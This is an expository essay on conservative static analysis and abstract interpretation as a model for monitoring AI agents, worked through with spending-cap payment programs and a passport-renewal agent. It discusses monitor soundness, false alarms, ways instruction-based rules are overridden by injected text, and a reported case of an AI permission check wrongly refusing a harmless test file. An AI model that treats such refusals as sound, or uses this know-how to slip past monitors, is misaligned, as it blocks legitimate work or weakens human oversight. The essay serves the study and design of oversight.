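# Conservative static analysis as a model for AI oversight relative to a monitor

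## Policies, monitors and false alarms

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools that let it write files, run programs and move money. Companies that deploy agents usually check the model's output before it takes effect. The check may be a list of forbidden commands, a second language model that assesses the output, or a static analyzer, which examines a program's code without running it. A conservative static analyzer accepts a program only when it can prove that nothing forbidden can happen in any run. It therefore misses no violation, as long as its assumptions hold, but it rejects some harmless programs. Patrick and Radhia Cousot developed abstract interpretation, the theory of such analyzers, in the late 1970s. The theory defines precisely what a check can and cannot guarantee, which makes it a useful model for overseeing AI systems. It also raises the question of whether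 anyone has broken a rule when a check refuses something harmless.

Suppose a company lets an agent order spare parts, and its policy caps the total spending of any program at 100. The agent needs one part, which costs 60 at either of two suppliers. It submits this program:

```
in_stock = (supplier A has the part)
if in_stock:      pay supplier A 60
if not in_stock:  pay supplier B 60
```

The program looks up the stock once and keeps the answer, so exactly one of the two payments goes through and every run spends 60. The company's monitor still rejects the program, because its analysis treats the two payments separately and cannot rule out a total of 120.

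The manager who wrote the cap would probably say the agent didn't break the policy, since no more than 60 could ever have left the account. A security officer might say it did, reasoning that agents may submit only what the monitor accepts. A company that reports violations to a regulator, or trains the agent to avoid them, has to know whether this counts as a violation.

### Behaviour and policy

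The manager's answer depends on what the program does, which computer science has a standard way to define exactly. A trace is the sequence of actions in one run, and a program's behaviour is the set of all traces it can produce. The payment program has two traces. In one, supplier A has the part and receives 60. In the other, A does not have it and B receives 60. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), which later work on monitoring still draws on, represents runs as finite or infinite sequences. These can be sequences of machine-level actions, larger steps or program states.

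For AI agents, the sequence has to hold more information. In *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, by Alglave and Cousot (2026), each event records who acted, on what, with which authority, on what evidence and when. The traces also include events that the agent does not control, such as a user editing a form after the agent has checked it. For example, if the payment program had looked up the stock twice, once for each payment, supplier A could have sold its last part between the lookups, and both payments would have gone through. Guarding against a total of 120, as the monitor does, is therefore reasonable in principle but unnecessary for this program.

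A policy divides possible behaviours into permitted and forbidden ones. For the spending cap, let *T* be the set of traces in which the running total of payments never passes 100; a program complies if all its traces lie in *T*. Schneider defines a policy more broadly, as any condition on a whole set of runs, because some policies can't be judged one run at a time. Whether a program leaks a secret through a visible value, for example, depends partly on what that value would have been in other runs. Under the spending cap, each run can be judged separately, and a run that breaks the cap does so at a specific payment, after which no later step can make it compliant. Schneider, following Leslie Lamport, calls a policy with these features a safety property.

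Schneider also requires that the definition of a policy not depend on the mechanism that enforces it. Otherwise it would be trivial to say which policies the mechanism can enforce. The same requirement applies to the payment monitor. If "forbidden" meant "rejected by this monitor", the monitor would by definition reject everything forbidden, even if it rejected programs at random.

### What a monitor can get wrong

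A monitor is any procedure that accepts or rejects a program, an output or an action, before or during execution. Its refusal to accept is an alarm. Set against the policy, its verdict on a program can come out in four ways:

| | No run can spend more than 100 | Some run can spend more than 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor accepts | correct acceptance | miss |
| Monitor rejects | false alarm | correct alarm |

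Let *P* be the set of programs that comply with the policy and *A* the set that the monitor accepts. False alarms are programs in *P* but not in *A*, and misses are programs in *A* but not in *P*. A monitor is sound if it has no misses, meaning *A* is a subset of *P*, and exact if the two sets are the same. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) draw the same distinctions in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* and add the term "permissive" for a check that passes everything the policy permits. Soundness and permissiveness are each easy to achieve alone, since a monitor can avoid all misses by rejecting every program or avoid all false alarms by accepting every program.

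A soundness proof depends on assumptions, which deserve as much attention as the proof itself. The payment monitor adds up the amounts in a program's "pay" instructions, so its guarantee covers the company's money only if no other kind of instruction can spend any. Schneider raises this difficulty for a policy that bars a program from sending messages after it has read a file, because there may be many ways to send a message, some deep in the system, and whoever formalises the policy has to find them all. If the agent could also renew a subscription or draw on a supplier's credit, it could exceed the cap even if the proof about "pay" instructions was correct.

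Monitors that are not sound also raise false alarms. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the permission checks of two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, in which a language model decides whether the agent may go ahead. With the same OpenAI model as judge in both, the Codex check approved 30 of 30 harmless actions and the Claude Code check approved 14 of 15. The one refusal concerned a harmless test file, which the model classified as "irreversible local destruction". One false alarm in 45 is a low rate, but the experiment gives no matching figure for misses, because Li and colleagues did not search for harmful actions that the checks would approve. A conservative analyzer, by contrast, comes with a proof about misses but no guarantee about how often it will reject harmless programs.

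### Judging the code and watching the run

A static analyzer works before the code runs and covers every run the code allows. A run-time monitor follows a single run and can stop it before the next step. It can use the steps so far but, as Schneider points out, has no information about future steps or other possible runs. Amer and colleagues reserve the word "monitor" for checks at run time and call a check on the text a "guard", though both are monitors in the broad sense.

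For a spending cap, monitoring the run looks better. The monitor keeps a total and adds each payment to it before letting the payment through. The payment program would pass, because 60 is below 100, and the monitor would stop an overspending program at the payment that would take it past the cap. The monitor is exact if it checks every payment and can block each one. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a monitor handles an agent's tool calls. It holds each call and works out what state the call would lead to. If the policy permits that state, the call goes ahead. If not, the monitor discards the projected state and returns an explanation to the agent, which can then try something else.

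There are still reasons to judge code before it runs. Stopping a program partway can leave a task unfinished. For example, a program that pays 60 for a pump and then 60 for the motor that drives it would be stopped after buying only the pump. Databases avoid this problem with transactions, which make a series of steps happen completely or not at all. Li and colleagues found that agents have no equivalent, although some of their steps, such as sending an email, cannot be undone.

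What the monitor can observe also matters. If the agent sends its whole program to an outside payment service, which runs it out of the monitor's sight, the monitor can observe only the transfer and has to decide from the program's text whether to allow it. Amer and colleagues show that a run-time monitor in this position faces the same obstacle as any code analyzer.

### Why no analyzer is exact for every program

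No analyzer can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will break the spending cap. Consider a program that tries candidate solutions to a mathematical puzzle one after another and breaks the cap by paying out 200 as soon as it finds one that works. If the puzzle has no solution, the program searches forever and spends nothing. An analyzer that always gave a correct answer would therefore settle whether any puzzle of this kind has a solution. One such puzzle is whether some other program ever finishes, because running that program step by step is itself a search. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can answer this question correctly for all programs, so no such analyzer can exist. The same limit applies to any policy that judges programs purely by their behaviour, permitting some and forbidding others, as Henry Gordon Rice proved in the early 1950s.

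The payment program was rejected because of this particular monitor's coarse way of adding up, and a finer analysis would remove the false alarm. The program contains no search and has two short traces, so an analyzer that followed each of them to the end would accept it. Amer and colleagues note that exact analysis becomes possible again when programs are suitably restricted. If each program is certain to halt within a number of steps that can be computed from its text, running it for that long gives an exact answer. Rice's theorem therefore does not make this false alarm unavoidable. It rules out a refinement that would remove every false alarm, on every program, without introducing a miss.

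A general analyzer must make some errors, and a conservative one accepts false alarms to exclude misses. As Schneider explains, a mechanism that enforces a stricter policy than the intended one also enforces the intended one, but it may block runs that would have broken nothing, and in the limit it permits no runs at all. The payment monitor in effect enforces a stricter rule than the cap: submit only programs that this analysis can prove to stay within 100. The manager sees this rule as a means of enforcing the policy, while the security officer now treats it as the policy itself.

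### Anderson's reference monitor

Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the United States Air Force, dealt with computers shared by people with different security clearances. The worry was that a user with legitimate access might write programs to reach other people's secrets. A "reference" is an attempt by a program to reach a file, a device or another program. The reference monitor is the idea that every reference must pass a check against a list of what the user or program may do. Anderson calls the hardware and software that carry out this check the reference validation mechanism, and sets three requirements for it.

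The mechanism must be tamper-proof, because a check gives no protection if a hostile program can alter it. The system must always invoke the mechanism, and any programs that run with the check suspended become part of the security apparatus and must meet the same standard. The mechanism must also be small enough to analyze and test completely, because otherwise nobody has a basis for certifying that it works in all cases.

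Anderson's example of failure is the HIS 635 computer with its operating system, GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs had to call the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that confinement switched off, so the check did not always apply. Treating the operating system itself as the checking mechanism would not solve the problem, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to examine completely, and testers had already broken into it more than once.

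The requirements carry over to AI agents with little change. The payment monitor meets them if every payment has to pass through it, the agent cannot edit it, and it is simple enough for someone to check in full. Li and colleagues applied the three requirements to common defences for agents. Rules in the agent's instructions, such as a sentence telling it never to spend more than 100, met none. The model may not follow the rule, and text from a file or a web page enters through the same input and can override it. Nobody can verify beforehand how a neural network will respond. A sandbox, which confines the agent from outside at the level of the host computer, met all three.

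A monitor can meet all of Anderson's requirements and still leave open what counts as a violation. In Anderson's scheme, an outside authority decides who may do what, and the mechanism only looks up that decision, which leaves little room for false alarms. There is much more room for them when a monitor has to estimate what a program might do, and in that case someone may propose treating the monitor's verdicts as the standard for what counts as a violation.

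In this other sense, a fixed reference monitor is one named, frozen version of a monitor, such as version 3 of the company's analyzer, whose verdicts define compliance. It is a standard to measure against, like a reference weight. This idea is independent of Anderson's. Auditors could apply version 3 a year later to programs that ran without any check, and it would then fail Anderson's demand for constant use. A mechanism that meets all of Anderson's demands could also receive an authorised update every month, and so provide no fixed standard.

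### Four answers

The company can settle the case of the payment program in four ways. One is to judge programs by their behaviour. The policy then concerns what programs do, so the agent complied and the monitor raised a false alarm. Alglave and Cousot set up their account of agents along these lines. They use one condition for the events the application's policy allows and another for the events the safeguard accepts, and connecting the two requires a proof.

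A policy can define a violation as whatever a frozen version of a monitor rejects. If the policy names version 3, an agent whose program version 3 rejects has broken the policy, even if version 4 later accepts the same program. This sort of policy has no settled name, but "monitor-relative" describes it well enough.

A third option, also monitor-relative, is to judge the program by whichever version of the analyzer is currently in use. The program is then in violation today but will comply once an update lets the analyzer prove that the two payments are mutually exclusive, even though the program's code hasn't changed.

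The company can instead write a tolerance for errors into the policy. Amer and colleagues recommend that, wherever exact enforcement is impossible, the policy state which errors it tolerates, at what rate, under what conditions of use and against which adversary, and who reviews the cases that go wrong. The rejected program then adds one to the count of false alarms without settling anything about the agent, and the company has to check whether false alarms are still within the rate it agreed to accept.

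## How a conservative analyzer works

Choosing between these four answers requires some idea of what an alarm is evidence of. The alarm on the payment program came from how the monitor calculates, and abstract interpretation is the general theory of such calculations. An analyzer based on this theory analyzes a program's text using simplified descriptions, such as "some amount from 0 to 60", instead of actual amounts. According to Miné's tutorial on abstract interpretation, the aviation, car and space industries routinely use such analyzers to help ensure that critical software is correct.

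*Abstract interpretation* (Yallop, 2023) presents the method in three parts. The designer picks a set of descriptions, works out what each kind of instruction does to a description, and has the analyzer repeat the calculation until the result stops changing. The theory gives the conditions under which the result covers everything the program can do.

### Three payment programs

Suppose that the cap is still 100, that all amounts are whole numbers, and that the agent submits three programs:

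```
Program A:  x = some amount from 0 to 60
            pay the first supplier x
            pay the second supplier 60 - x

Program B:  x = some amount from 0 to 60
            y = some amount from 0 to 60
            pay the first supplier x
            pay the second supplier y

Program C:  x = some amount from 0 to 40
            y = some amount from 0 to 40
            pay the first supplier x
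            pay the second supplier y
```

Program A always spends 60 on an order, which it splits between two suppliers depending on how much the first one has in stock. The payment program that the company's monitor rejected is a special case of A, in which x is either 60 or 0. Program B buys two unrelated parts and spends 120 if both cost 60. Program C does the same with cheaper parts and never spends more than 80. Only B can exceed the cap, but an analyzer that works with intervals rejects both A and B.

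### Everything the program can do

The theory starts from a mathematical description of all the program's possible executions, called its concrete semantics. *Abstract interpretation* (Cousot, 2021) explains that this can be a set of traces or, more simply, the set of states the program can reach at each point in its text. A state records the value of every variable and the total spent so far. States are enough for a spending cap, because a run breaks the cap exactly when it reaches a state with a total over 100.

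Each instruction then turns one set of states into another. If *X* is the set of states the program may be in before an instruction *f*, then *f*(*X*) is the set it may be in afterwards. Once program A has chosen x, there are 61 possible states, one for each value. After the first payment the total equals x, and after the second it is 60 in all 61 states. Write *P* for the whole program, *I* for the states it may start in and *Q* for the states with a total of at most 100. Since payments only ever add to the total, it is enough for these three programs to check the end, and the program complies if and only if

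*P*(*I*) ⊆ *Q*.

*Analyzing Program Analyses* (Giacobazzi, Logozzo and Ranzato, 2015) puts the verification question in this form. For program A, a computer could answer it by listing the 61 states. But a program with ten independent amounts, each with 61 possible values, has more than 700 quadrillion states, a program with a loop may have infinitely many, and Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that gets every case right. The analyzer therefore replaces the set of states with a description small enough to store and calculate with.

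### Intervals

The set of available descriptions is the abstract domain. The Cousots introduced one of the oldest and simplest domains, which consists of intervals [*a*, *b*] and an empty description, ⊥. The ends of an interval may be infinite, and ⊥ describes code that no run reaches.

Two functions connect sets of integers with intervals. The abstraction map α takes a set to the smallest interval containing it, so α(*X*) = [min *X*, max *X*]. The concretization map γ takes an interval to the set of all integers in it. In the original payment program, the first supplier receives either 0 or 60, and α({0, 60}) = [0, 60]. Applying γ to this interval gives 61 integers, 59 of which were not in the original set. The interval is an over-approximation because it contains every value that occurs and some that never do.

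Write *a* ⊑ *b* when description *a* is at least as tight as *b*, which for intervals means that *a* lies inside *b*. The condition that ties the two maps together, called a Galois connection, is that for every set *X* and every description *a*,

α(*X*) ⊑ *a* if and only if *X* ⊆ γ(*a*).

The company wants to know whether the right-hand side holds, for instance whether all possible totals lie between 0 and 100, but this means comparing sets that may be infinite. A computer can check the left-hand side in two steps, by comparing the ends of two intervals.

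The condition also guarantees that α(*X*) is the best description of *X*. When *a* is α(*X*), the left-hand side is true, so *X* ⊆ γ(α(*X*)), which means the description covers every value in *X*. If another description *a* also covers *X*, the condition gives α(*X*) ⊑ *a*, so *a* is no tighter. *The Program Logic of Abstract Interpretation* (2026) calls α(*X*) the most precise over-approximation of *X*. Some domains do not always have a best description. For example, there is no smallest convex polygon around a disc, because any polygon that contains the disc has a corner that can be trimmed.

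When a program has several variables, the analyzer keeps one interval for each. The pairs of payments that program A can make are (0, 60), (1, 59) and so on up to (60, 0). On a graph, these 61 points form a diagonal line. Two separate intervals can only describe a rectangle, which here is the square where both payments are between 0 and 60. That square contains 61 × 61 = 3,721 points.

In *Analyzing the Analyzers*, Zheng and Yao (2026) propose measuring how much precision a domain loses by counting the extra points. In one of their examples, x and y are positive and their product is at most 6. Intervals describe this with a square of 36 points, 22 of which break the original condition. For program A, the same count gives 3,660 extra points. Most are harmless because their sums are 100 or less. The false alarm comes from the 210 points in one corner of the square, such as (60, 60) and (45,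 58), whose sums are over 100. Program B has the same square, but every point in it, including those 210, is a pair of payments that some run can make.

### Calculating with descriptions

Each instruction *f* needs a counterpart, written *f*♯, that works on descriptions. Adding two intervals means adding their ends: [*a*, *b*] + [*c*, *d*] = [*a* + *c*, *b* + *d*]. Subtraction is [*a*, *b*] − [*c*, *d*] = [*a* − *d*, *b* − *c*], because the smallest result comes from subtracting the largest value in the second interval, *d*, from the smallest value in the first, *a*.

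An abstract step *f*♯ is sound if, for every set *X*,

α(*f*(*X*)) ⊑ *f*♯(α(*X*)).

On the left, the real instruction acts on the real states, and α then describes the outcome. On the right, the analyzer calculates a new description from an existing one. Soundness requires the calculated description to cover the description of the real outcome. *A Modular Framework for Stack-Heap and Value Abstractions (Extended Version)* (2026) gives an equivalent condition, *f*(γ(*a*)) ⊆ γ(*f*♯(*a*)) for every description *a*. This condition does not use α, so it also works for domains, such as convex polygons, that lack a best description.

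The analysis of a whole program is sound if every step is sound. Suppose description *a* covers the states before instruction *f*, and instruction *g* comes next. Because *f*♯ is sound, *f*♯(*a*) covers every state after *f*. Because *g*♯ is also sound, *g*♯(*f*♯(*a*)) covers every state after *g*. The same argument extends to any number of instructions. The designers therefore prove soundness once for each kind of instruction, and the guarantee holds for every program later written with those instructions, including programs that an agent wrote and no person has read.

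Soundness alone asks for very little. A step that always returned "any number at all" would be sound, though useless. At the other extreme is the best abstract step,

α ∘ *f* ∘ γ,

which means expanding the description into all the states it covers, applying the real instruction to each, and describing the results. As Giacobazzi and colleagues explain, a step is sound exactly when its results are never tighter than those of the best step. Zheng and Yao add that the formula is a definition and does not by itself provide a method, since γ(*a*) may contain far too many states to go through. For addition and subtraction of separate intervals, the rules above happen to give the best step.

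Applying these rules to the three programs gives the following results:

| | Program A | Program B | Program C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First payment | [0, 60] | [0, 60] | [0, 40] |
| Second payment | [60, 60] − [0, 60] = [0, 60] | [0, 60] | [0, 40] |
| Calculated total | [0, 120] | [0, 120] | [0, 80] |
| Totals that can occur | 60 | 0 to 120 | 0 to 80 |
| Verdict at a cap of 100 | false alarm | true alarm | correct acceptance |

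By the time the analyzer adds up the payments, its descriptions of programs A and B are identical, so no rule for reading the final interval could separate them. If the analyzer accepted A, it would also have to accept B and would miss a real violation, so a sound analyzer must reject both.

The analyzer loses precision on program A even though each step is the best one available for intervals, because a chain of best steps need not be the best step for the chain as a whole. If the analyzer treated x + (60 − x) as a single operation, the formula α ∘ *f* ∘ γ would give [60, 60]. When it works in two steps, it records that 60 − x lies between 0 and 60 but drops the fact that 60 − x is small whenever x is large. Giacobazzi and colleagues give a similar case, x + x × (−1) for x between 1 and 2. The result is always 0, and the best single step gives [0, 0], but the usual step-by-step calculation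 gives [−1, 1]. Finer domains that can record relations between variables avoid some of these losses but need more time and memory.

### Loops

The amount of work so far depends on the length of the program. A loop can repeat an instruction many times, or forever, and the analyzer still has to finish. Consider a program that pays in instalments:

```
total = 0
while total < 60:  pay 10, which adds 10 to total
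```

At the top of the loop the total can be 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 60. This set *T* satisfies the equation *T* = *F*(*T*), where *F*(*T*) consists of 0 and *t* + 10 for every *t* in *T* below 60. A solution to this equation is called a fixpoint of *F*. There are other fixpoints, such as the set that also includes every negative multiple of 10. The real set is the smallest, called the least fixpoint, because it contains only the values the program can reach from its starting state.

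The analyzer solves the same equation with intervals. It begins with [0, 0], goes through the loop once, and joins the result to the interval it already has, which means taking the smallest interval that contains both. This gives [0, 10], then [0, 20], and after four more rounds [0, 60]. In the next round, the test "total < 60" cuts [0, 60] down to [0, 59]. Adding 10 gives [10, 69], and joining gives [0, 69]. Another round changes nothing, so the analyzer stops. The loop ends only when the total is at least 60, so the final interval is [60, 69]. The actual total is exactly 60, because the value 59 never occurs. The analyzer still accepts the program, because 69 is below the cap.

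The analyzer can safely stop at this point. If another pass through the loop takes a description *a* to something no wider than *a*, then no run that starts inside *a* can leave it. The starting state is inside *a*, so every state the program can reach at the top of the loop is too, however many times the loop repeats. Any description that is stable in this sense will do, even if it is not the least fixpoint, though a wider one may cause more false alarms.

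The rounds may never reach a stable description, however. The agent could have written the same instalments with a counter:

```
total = 0
count = 0
while count < 6:  pay 10, which adds 10 to total
                  count = count + 1
```

The interval for the counter settles at [0, 6], but the interval for the total keeps growing, from [0, 10] to [0, 20] to [0, 30] and so on. The loop never tests the total, and separate intervals cannot record that the total is ten times the counter, so the analysis as described would never finish.

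Widening forces the analysis to finish. A widening, written ∇, combines the previous description with the new one. The result must cover both, so that no state the program can reach is lost, and any sequence of descriptions built with it must stop changing after finitely many rounds. The usual widening for intervals keeps a bound that has not moved and replaces one that has moved outward with infinity. For either loop, [0, 0] ∇ [0, 10] is [0, +∞), which is stable.

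Widening ensures that the analysis terminates, but it causes false alarms. The total is now "0 or more", so the analyzer cannot prove that it stays under any cap. For the loop that tests the total, the analyzer can regain precision by going through the loop once more from [0, +∞) and keeping the result. The test cuts the interval to [0, 59], adding 10 and joining with the start gives [0, 69], and the program passes again. The result is still sound, because applying a sound step to a description that covers all reachable states produces another description that covers them. Controlled passes of this sort are called narrowing.

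Further passes don't help with the counter, because the only test concerns the count. The total stays at [0, +∞) and the false alarm remains. Giacobazzi and colleagues show that this is a limit of intervals themselves. One of their examples lowers one variable from 9 to 0 while raising another from 0. The second variable always ends at 9, but an interval analysis can establish only that it is at least 0, even without widening. Widening loses further precision. As Giacobazzi and colleagues note, analyzers that use it no longer compute the best abstract result for each loop, and starting from a tighter description can sometimes lead to a wider result.

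### Same payments, different verdicts

Both loops make six payments of 10, and the analyzer accepts one and rejects the other. A similar change of wording removes the alarm on program A. Suppose the payment service also offers a single instruction that pays out a fixed sum and divides it between two suppliers:

```
Program A, rewritten:
  x = some amount from 0 to 60
  pay 60, of which x goes to the first supplier and the rest to the second
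```

The first supplier still receives x and the second 60 − x, but the analyzer now adds the constant 60 to the running total, gets [60, 60], and accepts the program. The payment program that the company's monitor rejected needs an even smaller edit. Its two tests are replaced with one, so that it pays the first supplier if the part is in stock and the second otherwise. The total is then [60, 60] on each branch, and joining the two branches gives [60, 60].

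A verdict therefore depends on how a program is written as well as on what it does. Giacobazzi and colleagues proved a general version of this in 2015. Their example uses a coarser domain than intervals, one that records only whether a number is positive, negative, zero or unknown. Two programs set y to 2 and z to 3. One then computes y × z, and the other computes y × (z − 1) + y. Both get 6. The sign analysis finds that y × z is positive because y and z are both positive. In the other program, it cannot determine the sign of z − 1 from the sign of z, because z might be 1, so the sign of the result is unknown too. An analyzer using this domain to prove that the result is positive would accept the first program and raise an alarm on the second.

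They call an analysis complete for a program if its result is exactly what α would give when applied to the program's real results, so the calculation loses no information beyond what α discards. They show that an analysis can be complete for one program but not for an equivalent one, so completeness depends on more than what a program computes. They also show that the only abstractions complete for all programs are the one that simplifies nothing and the one that answers "don't know" to everything, neither of which is useful.

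Bruni, Giacobazzi and colleagues strengthened the result in *Abstract Extensionality* (2020). They prove that for every abstraction apart from those two extremes, some pair of programs computes the same thing but gets different results from the analyzer, and they show how to construct such a pair. In their example for intervals, one program counts down from 10 to 0 in steps of 1, and another counts down from 10 in steps of 2, stopping once it is no longer above 1. Both end at 0. The analyzer proves this for steps of 1, but for steps of 2 it can establish only that the result is 0 or 1. It also gives "0 or 1" for a third program, which counts up from −9 in steps of 2 and ends at 1. The second and third programs therefore get the same result despite computing different things, as programs A and B do.

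Bruni and colleagues find that, for a wide class of abstract domains, an automatic procedure can take any program the analyzer handles without loss and turn it into an equivalent one that causes false alarms. Programmers can use this to hide how their code works. The reverse is harder, and for infinitely many abstractions no automatic procedure can remove the false alarms from every program without changing the program's results. Carpenter and Giacobazzi (2026), in *Elusive but Coverable*, attribute this dependence on how a program is written to the effect seen in program A, that combining the best abstract steps can lose information that no single step loses.

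For a simple policy like the spending cap, though, an agent can always get a compliant program accepted by adding a test. Before each payment, the program checks what the new total would be, as a run-time monitor would, and stops if it is over 100. For the last payment in program A, the interval analyzer calculates that the new total would be in [0, 120], the test narrows this to [0, 100], and the analyzer accepts the program. If the original program complied, the test never stops it, and the suppliers receive the same payments as before. Adding the test to program B also gets it accepted, but changes its behavior, since runs that would have spent more than 100 now stop early.

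Rewording cannot get a violation past a sound analyzer. The soundness proof covers every program text, so the analyzer rejects every version of a program that can spend 120. Wording affects the result only for programs that comply. The analyzer rejects program A and accepts its rewritten version, although both send the same money to the same suppliers. A policy about spending has to treat the two alike, so it cannot simply forbid whatever this analyzer rejects.

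### What a verdict proves

When the analyzer accepts program C, it has proved that no run breaks the policy by spending more than 100. Because the analyzer is sound, its final description covers every state the program can reach, and in all of those states spending is within [0, 80], which lies inside the policy's range of [0, 100]. The proof holds even for runs that nobody has tried. Testing cannot guarantee this because it tries only some cases, which is why Cousot lists it among the unsound methods. Acceptance does not show that the program meets other policies. Program C might still order the wrong parts or buy from a supplier that the company has banned.

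An alarm shows only that the second inclusion failed, meaning that the calculated description does not fit within the policy. The part outside the policy may correspond to a real run, as with program B, or to none, as with program A. Cousot's lecture describes both cases and points out that a sound analyzer must raise an alarm in either. To show that a program can break the cap, someone has to find a run that does so. This is easy for program B, where setting both amounts to 60 is enough. The search would fail for program A, but a failed search on a longer program may simply have missed a run that breaks the cap.

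Giacobazzi and colleagues show that every alarm is real if the analysis is complete for the program and the domain can express the policy exactly. Intervals can express "at most 100" exactly, and they lose no information on program B, whose possible payments fill the whole square, so the alarm on B is as conclusive as an acceptance. The analysis loses information on program A, so the alarm there proves nothing about the program. Giacobazzi and colleagues suggest ranking alarms lower when nobody can prove the analysis complete.

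This ranking can't be fully automated. Giacobazzi and colleagues prove that, for any abstraction other than the two extremes, no procedure can list all the programs for which the abstraction is complete, or all those for which it is incomplete. Carpenter and Giacobazzi find that the difficulty persists even for a single given set of starting states. An analyzer can include a partial test that recognises many cases, but a person will always have to investigate some alarms.

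False alarms need not be common. The web page *Abstract Interpretation* reports that industry has used analyzers with very few false alarms, or none, for specific families of programs and properties. Cousot recommends refining the analysis for the field in which it will be used. For example, a company whose agents write mostly short purchasing programs could collect the patterns that cause false alarms, such as an order split between two suppliers, and build the analyzer to handle them.

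### What the proof assumes

The guarantee for an accepted program depends on the concrete semantics correctly describing what the program's instructions do. Suppose the payment service charges a fee of 15 for every transfer, and the semantics omits it. Program C can then cost the company 80 plus two fees, or 110, although the analyzer has proved that it stays within 80. The guarantee also depends on the ranges assumed at the start of each program. If x comes from a supplier's price list and nothing enforces the limit of 60, the range [0, 60] is unjustified.

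The software also has to carry out the analysis as designed. A programmer might mistakenly subtract intervals by subtracting lower end from lower end and upper end from upper end, following the pattern for addition. For a program that pays 160 − x, with x between 0 and 60, the correct result is [100, 160], which causes an alarm. The faulty rule gives [160, 100], an interval whose lower end is above its upper end. If the software treats this as the empty description ⊥, which means that no run reaches the payment, it will accept a program that can spend 160.

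Mistakes like this are hard to rule out by testing, because analyzers are complicated and their inputs are whole programs. Jacques-Henri Jourdan and colleagues presented Verasco, an analyzer for most of the C programming language, in a 2015 paper that Yallop's lecture includes as a reading. They note that an analyzer may contain bugs even if it is based on abstract interpretation, and that anyone who wants to use one for certification, for example in aviation, has to supply evidence that it is sound. They therefore proved the analyzer itself correct with Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step. They also connected Verasco to a compiler that had been proved correct, so the guarantee extends from the source code to the machine code that runs.

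A proof of this kind removes the need to trust the analyzer's programmers. It still relies on the semantics of the language, since soundness means agreement with that semantics. Even if Coq checked every step of a proof about the payment analyzer, program C would still go over the cap if the semantics left out the transfer fee.

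## The view that a policy concerns behaviour and a monitor only gives evidence

The alarm on program A, which splits a payment of 60 between two suppliers, proved nothing about the program. The manager who wrote the spending cap would treat it only as a reason to look more closely. On this view, only the policy determines what counts as a violation, and a monitor's verdicts are evidence about whether one can happen. That evidence can be strong or weak, but it doesn't change what the agent did.

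### Policies that no monitor can enforce

Schneider defined policies without reference to monitors to ask which of them a monitor can enforce. A monitor cannot enforce some policies that people have good reason to want. For example, a customer who has paid for a service wants to receive it. A run-time monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else until the seller has provided the service, but it cannot make the seller provide it, because a seller who stops takes no step the monitor could block.

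A rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a shared resource is a safety property, but a monitor can't enforce it, because time keeps passing after the monitor halts the program. If the limit counts the program's own steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it by halting the program before it exceeds the limit. Someone who accepted only enforceable policies would have to give up the rule about seconds, even though users care about how many seconds they wait.

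Several mechanisms can also enforce the same policy. Besides run-time monitors, Schneider describes tools that insert checks into a program before it runs, and proof-carrying code, where a program comes with a machine-checkable proof that it complies. The interval analyzer rejects Program A, a monitor that keeps a running total lets it finish, and a proof checker would accept a proof that the two payments add up to 60. If a violation were defined as whatever the mechanism in use rejects, the company could clear the agent by buying a different mechanism. With a policy about spending, the company can judge all the mechanisms by the same standard and find out which ones miss violations and which raises the fewest false alarms.

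### The passport agent

Alglave and Cousot apply this separation to AI agents, whose actions often rest on evidence that can go out of date. In their running example, an app helps a user called Oma renew her British passport. Oma picks the type of renewal, the app checks her picture and form, and Oma confirms the draft. The app can then mark the draft as ready to submit. If Oma later edits a required field, the message that the draft passed its checks is still in the agent's context, the text that the language model works from. That message is still true of the old draft but is not evidence about the new one.

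The framework puts two separate conditions on a proposed event such as "mark this draft ready". One, called AllowedEvent, is the application's policy. It takes the trace so far, the state of the world and the proposed event, and it either permits the event or does not. The other, called AcceptOK, is what the monitor has to establish before it lets the event through. (Alglave and Cousot call the monitor a safeguard or a guard.)

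AcceptOK combines five checks. Every claim in the event's message must be reliable. Every further claim the specification requires at that point must have a reliable message. Each claim that needs evidence must have a witness, meaning an earlier recorded event that supports it and no later event has invalidated. Any confirmation or permission the step requires must be on record. Finally, the specification must permit the requested change to the world, and the predicted result must match what the request would produce.

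The framework keeps three collections of knowledge: the accepted facts and rules of the domain, the material drawn from sources such as official web pages and scans, and the messages in the agent's context. Each collection can support a statement, its negation, both or neither. A claim counts as "reliable" only if a message asserts it, a source supports that particular claim, and all three collections support it without also supporting its negation.

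Suppose a faulty component ignores draft numbers and concludes from the checks on Oma's old draft that the new one is ready. The message is then supported only by the context, so the claim is not reliable. Alglave and Cousot include a language model that, given the same context, can return either this message or the correct one about the old draft. The monitor judges each output separately, accepting the correct one and rejecting the other.

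### A recorded edit and an unrecorded one

In the example, the policy permits marking a draft ready if the trace holds current evidence for the type of renewal, the picture, the form and the confirmation. Suppose Oma edits the form after the app has marked her first draft ready, and a service records the edit. The app then proposes to mark the second draft ready, citing the four old events. The recorded edit has invalidated the form check, no event supports any claim about the second draft's picture or form, and Oma has not confirmed it. The policy forbids the step, so the monitor's rejection is a correct alarm.

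Suppose instead that Oma edits the form just before the app marks the first draft ready, and that nothing records the edit. The trace still shows the four events with nothing after them, so the evidence counts as current and the policy permits the step. But AcceptOK fails, because the specification allows the mark only on the current draft, which is now the second one. The monitor therefore removes a step that the policy permits, which is a false alarm by the definitions used so far, though Oma would probably not object.

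Alglave and Cousot found a similar gap when they tested their software on invented applications. The written policy permitted exporting two PDF files, one of a draft the user had confirmed and one of a draft that had changed since the user confirmed it. The monitor allowed the first export but blocked the second, partly because its evidence was out of date.

Such cases seem to support the other side. The monitor's rule served Oma better than the written policy did, so the company might as well make that rule the policy. Here it can do so by adding to AllowedEvent a requirement that the draft be the current one. But someone must first decide that this rejection exposed a gap in the policy, while the rejection of program A exposed a weakness in the analyzer. The verdicts don't distinguish the two cases, since both are rejections. The cases differ in behaviour. The app was about to mark as ready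 a draft that Oma had replaced, whereas program A would have spent 60. The company needs these facts about behaviour to correct its monitor as much as to correct its policy.

### Guarantees for whole runs

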